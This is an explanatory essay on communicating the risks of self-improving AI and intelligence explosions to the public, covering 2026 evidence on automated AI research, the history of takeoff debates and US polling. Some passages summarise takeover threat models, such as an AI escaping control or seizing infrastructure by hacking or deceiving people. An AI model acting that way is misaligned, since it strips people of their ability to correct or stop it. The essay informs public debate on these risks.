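# Communicating the risks of sudden AI progress and self-improving AI to non-specialists

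## What audiences are asked to believe about self-improving AI

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. The mathematician I. J. Good sketched the idea in the 1960s, when it was pure speculation. Some of the largest AI companies are now working on parts of it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of its internal work, OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

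Many people who warn about advanced AI base their case on the prediction that AI will take over AI research, improve itself, and advance faster than institutions can respond. That is a lot to ask someone who has never followed the field to believe. The warning combines several claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### The claim in steps

Taken apart, the warning runs like this:

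1. AI systems do a growing share of the designing, coding, running and analysing of AI experiments that human researchers now do. This is automated AI research.
2. As a result, AI progress gets faster.
3. The faster progress feeds on itself, because each better system is also a better researcher. If the loop squeezes years of progress into months or less, it becomes an intelligence explosion.
4. Lawmakers, companies and the public cannot adapt in time. One danger is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built. Some advocates add existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

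The argument about self-improving AI has several steps, and a listener can accept the early ones without accepting the rest. A programmer who uses AI tools all day may agree that AI does much of the work but doubt that progress has sped up, because typing code was never the slow part. An economist may accept the speed-up but expect it to level off. Someone else may accept that AI will keep speeding up its own development but trust governments to step in.

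If a listener gives each of the four steps in the argument an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. A person can therefore find every step likely and the full story less likely than not. Advocates can partly answer this by pointing out that ordinary fast progress could also move faster than a legislature can respond, so the worry about institutions doesn't strictly depend on AI improving itself.

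"Fast" progress can mean several things. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task they complete about half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. If the time horizon doubles at regular short intervals, progress is fast but steady.

A capability jump is a large rise in capability over a short time, whatever its cause. METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) described a possible one in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was estimated at about 12. The error range on the newer figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the increase may have been tiny or enormous. A jump doesn't require AI to do the research, because a bigger training run or a new method devised by humans could also cause one.

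Automated AI research means that machines do the research. A company could hand most of its research to machines and still progress at the old pace. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who builds mathematical models of intelligence explosions, treated automation and an explosion as separate questions when new evidence came out in November. The evidence moved Davidson strongly towards thinking that AI would soon do all AI research, but only moderately on whether an explosion would follow.

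### Five doublings

A made-up example shows how much depends on the self-improvement loop. Capability doubles in the first 12 months in every case, and the cases differ only in how long each later doubling takes. Five doublings multiply capability by 32.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes 0.7 times as long | 12 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | about 33 months |
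| Takes the same time | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 months |
| Takes 1.2 times as long | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | about 89 months |

In the accelerating case, the last three doublings, an eightfold rise, take about 13 months, which is roughly the time one doubling takes under steady progress. If the acceleration never stopped, an infinite number of doublings would fit within 40 months. That is impossible, so something has to stop it eventually. People who expect an explosion generally accept this and think the limit is well above human ability.

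The cases are hard to tell apart at the start. The first two doublings take about 20, 24 or 26 months, depending on the case, and real measurements are noisy enough to blur differences of that size. People also tend to misjudge growth curves. An advocate who waits for an unmistakable curve may have little time left to warn anybody, but speaking early means asking people to believe a claim before there is enough data to settle it.

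AI capability has no agreed unit of measurement. *General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) notes that each extra degree of temperature always means the same amount hotter, and that AI has no comparable scale. Any reported "doubling" is therefore of a stand-in, such as task length or a test score. A system that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful or twice as dangerous.

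Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends partly on diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Suppose the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much research, while better AI doubles the pace of research. That doubling would take 1.4 divided by 2, or 0.7 times as long as the last one. If it instead needed 2.4 times as much research, it would take 1.2 times as long, so progress would slow down even though AI was improving AI.

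Computing also limits progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. In that model, doubling the labour while the chips stay fixed multiplies total research effort by only the square root of two, about 1.4. In the accelerating case, 1.4 divided by 1.4 then gives one, so progress is steady instead of explosive.

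Cotra supposes that AI has doubled the overall pace of progress at a company, then works backwards to the increase in research labour this would require. Capability comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Squaring that gives a four- to ninefold rise in research labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the rise might by now be tenfold. Cotra takes this as a sign of how much AI already helps, but it is equally a sign of how much help is needed to double the pace.

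Some tasks are also hard to automate. If AI cannot speed up the work that fills half of a researcher's useful week, instant help with the other half can at most double the researcher's output. Readers of the forum LessWrong debated this limit in the comments on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa about productivity at Anthropic. The limit rises as AI learns to do more of the job, so the tasks that take longest to automate matter most.

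### The evidence in late 2026

There is strong evidence that AI does a growing share of AI research. The evidence that this has sped up overall progress is decent for one company and disputed elsewhere. Nobody has yet observed AI improving AI for long enough to know whether the gains compound.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's November figures, which showed time horizons on its largely software tasks doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling rate seems more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), redid METR's calculations to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each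 task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

The word "checkable" matters in that account. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to MIT Technology Review reporting relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what is worth testing is a large part of research, and it could plausibly remain hard to automate.

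AI companies publish their own figures for work that AI completes. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) gives the share of tasks that its agents finished without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI put the share at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

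Anthropic said in August that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The research institute GovAI repeats the figure in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026). The two companies count different things, so 46% and 26% are not directly comparable.

Neither number measures the pace of progress. OpenAI wrote in September that overall progress probably would not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People there still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Ramez Naam (2026) argued the point more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times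 as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to predicting a date directly from METR's chart. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI's share of the work is rising, since OpenAI's own numbers rose steeply between March and October.

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff, who had deep access to the company, concluded that capabilities there had been advancing at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far. But outsiders have to take a good deal on trust, because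 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

Anthropic staff informally estimated their own gain from AI at about twelvefold, which Cotra noted was close to the tenfold estimate. It would be unwise to rely on that match. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report's use of a staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

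Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It published this finding in October alongside Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It attributed its new model's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

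The companies may really differ, or they may just measure differently. Davidson reads the Anthropic result as ruling out the strongest bottleneck views, since progress there doubled without running into a shortage of computing power. A later shortage remains plausible, and Davidson always considered that kind more believable.

### What AI researchers themselves dispute

Audiences often hear that "the experts" believe claims about self-improving AI, or that they don't. Field, Douglas and Krueger examined the question most closely in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry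 or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it amplifies other risks, since faster progress would bring them sooner. Seventeen feared that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or govern it. But 16 of the 25 expressed scepticism at some point about explosive growth. A researcher can doubt that automating AI research will lead to explosive growth and still rank it among the top risks, because the stakes are so high if it does.

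*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a plainer account for general readers, traced the disagreement to the word "recursive". Interviewees agreed that AI can improve AI development, but disagreed about whether the improvements compound, and how soon. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the path ahead, 12 expected existing trends in scaling to continue until AI could match human AI researchers, while the others saw large obstacles. Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out research from having the ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily enough but have difficulty telling good ones from bad. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews.

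Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw a need for some breakthrough. Interviewees explained the split by saying that believers go to work at the companies, that employees there see progress beat expectations at first hand, and that the companies answer to investors and have a strong incentive to exaggerate. One doctoral student said that academics who raised such themes risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A non-specialist who asks two well-qualified people may therefore get confident but opposite answers.

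Interviewees also disagreed about how much of this the public would see. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep their research-capable models in-house and only four expected a public release. If the first group is right, the public will see less evidence just as the claim becomes easier to prove.

The counts deserve some caution. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and people willing to spend an hour on self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than most of their colleagues do. Seven were recruited through their publications on the subject, eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through personal networks, including an AI safety training programme. One author coded the themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted interviewees into some of the categories. Field's essay says the interviewees agreed that recursive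 improvement is possible, but the paper counts two who clearly dismissed the premise. The interviews also took place before any of the 2026 evidence, and some participants may have changed their views since.

### What a message can change, and how to find out

People who hear an advocate's warning may respond in at least four ways. They may believe it, meaning they think the claim is true or likely. They may worry about it. They may make it a priority, ranking it high against other issues such as prices or health care. Or they may act on it by calling a representative, giving money, changing their vote or, if they are legislators, drafting a bill.

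Belief, worry, priority and action often occur separately. A person can believe that AI will soon improve itself and be delighted, because they expect faster cures for disease. Another can be very worried about AI because of their job, without having heard that AI might improve itself. Priority is the easiest to misjudge from polls. When asked whether they are concerned about AI, many people will say yes, because the question has just brought AI to mind and agreeing takes no effort. The same people may never mention AI when asked to name the country's most important problem without a list to choose from. Action is even harder to observe, since people who say in a questionnaire that they would sign a petition may not do so.

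Researchers mostly test messages in one of two ways. In a survey experiment, they split people into groups at random, give each group a different message and compare their answers afterwards. Suppose 1,000 people read a short text on self-improving AI and 1,000 read something unrelated, and 46% of the first group then support a new law, against 40% of the second. Because the split was random, the groups should be alike in everything else, so the six-point gap is a fair estimate of the text's effect. With groups of this size, though, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about four points.

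The meaning of a result also depends on what the comparison group reads. If that group reads a rival message about job losses, the difference between the groups shows which message works better, but finding no difference could mean that both worked or that neither did. Most survey experiments also pay people to read the whole message and question them within minutes. Voters who half-hear a claim on the news and answer a pollster three weeks later may well be less affected by it.

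In a before-and-after study, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after a message, often with no comparison group. This design is cheap and suits things that are hard to assign at random, such as a long film or a day-long workshop. Its weakness is that the results can change for reasons other than the message. Suppose 40% of viewers call AI risk urgent before a documentary and 52% do afterward. Some of those 12 points may come from a news story that broke the same week, from viewers who guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, or from bored and unconvinced people who left before the second questionnaire. A group that answered both times without seeing the film would help separate out the effect of the news story, but would do little about viewers who wanted to please the researchers.

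## Why advocates put speed at the centre of the warning

The idea of an intelligence explosion began as an argument for building advanced AI. I. J. Good, a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, opened a 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. Later writers kept most of his reasoning but reversed his conclusion. They also used speed to argue for different things, so objections to one version often don't apply to another.

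### From Good to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Good (1965) argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every such activity would also design better machines and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make" and thought it would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. He first presented the argument to specialists, at a University of California conference in October 1962 and a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963, according to a note in the paper that the blog post *Good 1964* reproduces.

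People who quote that line often leave off its final condition, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good later lost confidence in the idea. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat describes a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should read "extinction". Good now thought international competition would keep anyone from stopping a takeover by machines. Since Good drew opposite conclusions from the same intelligence explosion, predicting one is not enough to justify a warning. An advocate also has to show that people would fail to control the resulting machines.

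In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. A version for general readers appeared in *Whole Earth Review*. Vinge compared the change to the step from evolution to human thought. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die, while people can test it in their heads thousands of times faster, and superhuman minds would be faster again. He predicted a runaway "beyond any hope of control", which might surprise even the researchers who set it off. He also argued that anyone who held back would only let a rival get there first, so the most people could hope for was to influence the starting conditions.

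In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of AI progress on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* compares self-improvement to reinvesting the payments from a bond. The total from fixed yearly payments grows in a straight line, but if the owner reinvests them, growth is proportional to the sum already there and the total rises exponentially. Human brains had long improved technology, but technology had not yet redesigned human brains. Yudkowsky argued that once AI could redesign itself, progress should either fizzle out or "go FOOM", because only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would hold it to a pace that people could follow.

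A commenter correctly objected that m can take any value, so the equation allows both slow and fast growth. Yudkowsky also said that no mathematics could predict the path of a takeoff, so the claim rests on a judgement about which growth rates are common.

A few weeks before that post, Hanson had approached the question through history, in posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Tools have always helped people improve other tools, yet Hanson counted only three bursts of mutual improvement big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. The team publicly demonstrated the mouse and an early form of hypertext, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands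 of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

By 2011, the argument about speed had become an argument about who would end up with power. When the two debated in person that year, the motion was roughly that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would dominate more of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument to a far larger readership with *Superintelligence* (2014), which reached the New York Times bestseller list, according to the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016). Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" and did not base his case on growth curves. He modelled the rate of improvement as the effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it, and expected that effort to rise sharply once AI supplied most of it. The researcher Katja Grace summarised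 his three scenarios in a reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*. A slow takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. The length matters because it limits how people can respond; governments, for example, can negotiate a treaty in a decade but not in a few hours.

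This version of the warning does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, because even if human-level AI is a long way off, the step from there to superintelligence could be very fast. In an interview for general readers, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), Bostrom said that nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive, and cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by mid-century.

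The best-known public warning about AI mentions neither speed nor self-improvement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. People who disagreed about takeoff could sign the same statement, but it didn't explain how AI might cause extinction.

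Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, explained how AI could speed up its own development in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a series of essays whose main audience was the technology industry and the American national security establishment. He thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies could then run huge numbers of copies and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He argued that this speed makes AI a matter of national security, because a lead of months could decide a military contest. The United States would therefore have to guard its laboratories like weapons sites and stay far enough ahead of China to be able to slow down for safety when it matters. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* rests on a similar forecast.

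In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for readers who know nothing about the field. They want governments to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere. The book depends surprisingly little on an intelligence explosion, given Yudkowsky's part in the 2008 debate. Its central claim is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, however fast or slow progress is. The book treats speed as one difficulty among several, for instance when it compares AI to nuclear reactors, where a chain reaction can accelerate faster than operators can respond. In its fictional disaster, the AI escapes and gains a good deal of power before it makes itself much smarter.

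### What speed adds to the warning

Speed gives advocates an answer to people who would rather wait for something to go wrong and then fix it. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the argument that AI brings very rapid change, which could leave people too little time to make any real choices, and that a future they have no hand in choosing will probably be bad for them. Bostrom's interview includes the extreme case, in which "nothing unusual happens until all of a sudden we are all dead".

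If AI progress really would be so fast and show so few signs beforehand, that is a good reason to act early. But the audience can't test the warning against events, because a calm year fits it as well as an alarming one does. There are also reasons to start early that don't depend on speed. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and the danger is ten years away, negotiators need to begin now even if AI improves at a steady pace.

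Advocates also argue that speed takes away the chance to learn from mistakes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can do research to drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They say this would leave no time for the "slow trial and error" through which societies usually learn to handle a new technology. If a century's events happened in a decade, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours.

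AI Impacts records the fair reply that human decision-making has no fixed speed. AI could also help officials read, consult and draft faster. How much this helps probably depends on the decision. An AI adviser can summarise a thousand pages in a minute, but it can't speed up an election or a clinical trial very much.

Advocates also tend to conflate speed with irreversibility. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity gets only one real try at controlling a superintelligence, mainly because a failure would leave nobody to try again. That reason would apply even if the failure took twenty years to unfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the argument from speed to many problems short of extinction, such as new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the legal status of digital minds. They reject the view that everything depends on whether the first superintelligence has the right goals. Advocates can use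 their argument with audiences that find extinction hard to believe.

Advocates also claim that fast progress makes a small lead decisive. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader's system is about 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is eight times as capable.

Greater capability does not automatically bring decisive power, though. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. A thousandfold rise in its productivity would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and even a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest share of world output. Christiano agreed that a very rapid change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise.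 Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. This argument for concern therefore depends on speed, and probably on secrecy as well, because rivals can copy advances they can see.

The argument that a small lead could become decisive is also the one most likely to backfire. Hanson admitted during the 2008 debate that he would seize such power if he believed that the first to grab it would become invincible, that no deal was possible and that somebody worse was about to take it. A government that accepts the claim about small leads may well decide to race. Aschenbrenner wanted his readers to draw roughly that conclusion, and to use the lead for safety. Yudkowsky and Soares want the opposite policy, and a message that emphasises decisive leads could work against them.

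The newest reason is that people can now measure automated AI research. The 2008 debate relied on analogies with apes, farmers and Engelbart. As late as 2014, Grace used Google to show how weak the self-improvement loop was. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time. The 2026 figures from OpenAI and from METR's study of Anthropic are much larger. Completing tasks is not the same as saving time, but the Google example is no longer a good reason to dismiss the loop as negligible.

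These measurements make the start of the argument much easier to defend, but they don't show that the gains will keep compounding. They are also hard to reconcile with the claim that there would be no warning. If outside evaluators can track a speed-up as it happens and publish the result, people can see that something unusual is happening. An advocate who uses the charts should probably either stop saying that catastrophe would come without warning or argue that companies will stop sharing the data.

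### The case against leading with speed

Some people who are very worried about AI, notably Yudkowsky and Soares, think the danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Of the ten arguments AI Impacts lists, only one gives the pace of events as the reason people lose control. Another involves AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies. The rest concern risks like AI systems with harmful goals, people handing over decisions to more competent machines, and competition that pushes everyone to take risks. None of these depends on AI improving itself.

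The warning is harder to defend without speed. AI Impacts lists a counterargument to the claim that people will hand over control to more competent machines: people already manage to live with companies that are more competent than any individual, and they could keep track of which AI systems deserve trust and make them compete for users. That takes time, so an advocate who assumes slow progress has to explain why people would fail to correct course over many years. An advocate who assumes fast progress can say they wouldn't get the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by arguing that developers can't reliably see or set an AI's goals, but that is no easier to explain to a newcomer than an intelligence explosion.

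Christiano expects a more gradual rise. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side from Hanson with the post *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Christiano mainly argued that somewhat weaker AI would already have transformed the world before the most powerful AI arrived. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

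"Slow" is a misleading word for the growth Christiano describes. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, while the world economy, growing at 3% a year, takes more than two decades to double. An advocate could accept everything Christiano says and still tell a legislator that the law will not keep up. The advocate would, however, have to drop the claim that the change will come as a surprise. In a gradual rise, there are smaller accidents to learn from, and several competitors have systems of similar strength.

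Hanson later used a similar observation to argue for waiting. A LessWrong post, *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, quotes his view that recent systems were "relatively close to each other in their abilities", were improving gradually and showed no inclination to mount a coup. A reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, objects to reasoning from past trends. It argues that trends help correct a known bias, such as people's optimism about how long their own projects will take, but don't generally limit what can happen next. This seems right, but it shows only that Hanson's trends could break and gives no reason to expect that they will.

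Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the picture more thoroughly in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products people build with them, and both from the adoption of those products across society. Methods may advance quickly while adoption takes decades. Firms have to reorganise work around a new tool, regulators want evidence before they allow it into hospitals or aircraft, and developers learn many things only from real use. Electric motors brought large gains only after owners redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that could explode. They focus instead on how much power people give a system, since people can decide that. They conclude that societies should build resilience to many kinds of harm, because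 they will have time to adapt.

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies adopt their own products faster than anybody else. Automated AI research needs no customers and, in most places, no regulator's approval, so the slow spread of AI through hospitals is weak evidence of what happens inside a laboratory. METR's finding at Anthropic supports this reply, but Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

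Even if an intelligence explosion happened in a laboratory, the system would have to affect the outside world before it hurt anyone. If people must first choose to connect it to power grids, banks and weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor's delays apply and institutions have time to respond. If the system could take control of them itself, by hacking or by deceiving or paying people, those delays would protect nobody. The two sides disagree about whether it could do this at least as much as they disagree about growth rates, and an advocate who shows an audience only a steep growth curve has not addressed the question.

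Each added premise gives a sceptic another claim to reject. Grace broke Bostrom's case for a fairly fast takeoff into ten steps. One is true by definition and three follow from the others, which leaves six that a reader has to accept, and small doubts about each combine into a larger doubt about the conclusion. Grace doubted that the argument held, and thought the most controversial step was the one about what happens before AI does most of the work of improving itself. That step requires either that growth is already explosive or that AI is close to taking over most of that work.

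Some readers doubt more than the predicted speed. An economist at Econlib read the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky and agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually. But the economist was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, and gave as one reason that "observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination". Yudkowsky's argument about growth rates could not persuade a reader who already doubted the idea of a mind that makes itself smarter.

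Including an intelligence explosion in the warning weakens the case only if the conclusion depends on it. Suppose a listener sees a 20% chance of serious harm from AI without an explosion. If an advocate presents an explosion as another way things could go wrong, the listener's estimate of the total risk can only stay the same or rise. If the advocate says that AI is dangerous because an explosion will happen, a listener who rejects that claim may dismiss the 20% as well. Advocates therefore have reason to present speed as something that makes other dangers worse, though listeners may not distinguish between the two versions.

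Hanson approved of people working on the explosion even if its chances were small, but he also feared that if enough people overestimated those chances, other important possibilities would get too little attention. Bostrom holds in *Superintelligence* that stakes this high would justify the utmost seriousness even at a moderately small probability. Both can be right, since Bostrom is defending the work of some specialists and Hanson is worried about what a whole public thinks about. Later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson asked the people who warn about AI whether their reasoning should convince outsiders, and how many of those who agree that the risk is large agree for the same reasons. The signatories of the 2023 statement didn't have to agree on reasons. An advocate who opens with the explosion commits to one reason, and may lose allies who fear AI for others.

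## What the public already thinks about AI's speed and dangers

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, and most say they are concerned that it could threaten human survival. An advocate who warns about speed therefore starts with a fairly sympathetic audience, at least in the United States. But people can say AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to self-improvement, and in mid-2026 very few voters ranked AI among their most important issues.

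### How many people say AI is moving too fast

In October 2026, 64% of US adults told the polling centre AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). This view was already common before September, when a researcher quit Anthropic over the risk to humanity and large AI companies called for slower development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February. The figure in a January Fox News poll, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was not far below, and YouGov (2026) got a higher one in May.

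| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Who answered | Too fast | Too slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, via RealClearPolling | January | Registered voters | 59% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | Adults | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | Adults | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, via Associated Press | October | Adults | 64% | 8% |

These figures can't show a trend, because the pollsters asked slightly different questions. Fox asked about the "use" of AI rather than its development. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among the rest, 75% said "too quickly", well above AP-NORC's figure eight months later.

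Changes in opinion are safer to judge from one pollster repeating one question. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the figure was 55% by March 2026. A second release with the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put it at 53% in late September. Most of the increase seems to have come before the autumn's public argument about extinction. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that the share who say AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. With 1,277 respondents in the September poll, a three-point change could easily be chance.

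Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults also asked whether AI development was "moving faster than you expected", "not as fast" or "about as fast". Fifty-one per cent said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. AI's pace has therefore already surprised about half the public, but that doesn't mean they expect progress to accelerate.

Saying that AI is moving "too fast" is also a complaint rather than a forecast. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, named job losses as the main worry and described self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Theusch also mentioned *The Terminator*. A pollster would record either fear as the same answer, "too fast."

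Democrats and Republicans may be drifting apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that it was. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC the same. President Trump had by then opposed slowing AI down, so some Republicans may be following him, though the change of pollster could also explain part of the gap. The parties are closer on policy. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation in August.

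Polls conflict on whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from a think tank that favours regulation, reports that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI in June, against 73% of those 65 and over. In October, AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. Some of that reversal could be real, since Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes cooled most among young adults this year. Still, the evidence is too inconsistent to justify designing a message for one age group.

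### Fear of extinction and loss of control

In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and about half of those were very concerned. The wording makes it easy to express concern, because "could potentially" covers even a remote chance. In a poll of voters by the magazine The Argument a few months earlier, only 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The September news may account for some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from asking about concern in one poll and likelihood in the other.

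The public tends to worry more about people misusing AI than about loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. This is awkward for advocates who warn about machines escaping human correction, but it doesn't mean that the public dismisses their warning. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

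CBS found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

Swedes were more sceptical two years earlier. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey conducted between June and October 2024. A random sample of 4,046 people were invited, and 1,026 responded. One question asked whether AI development would lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". About 66% said it would not and 34% said it would. Of all respondents, 9.5% expected such machines within ten years, 13.7% in 11 to 20 years and 10.8% later than that.

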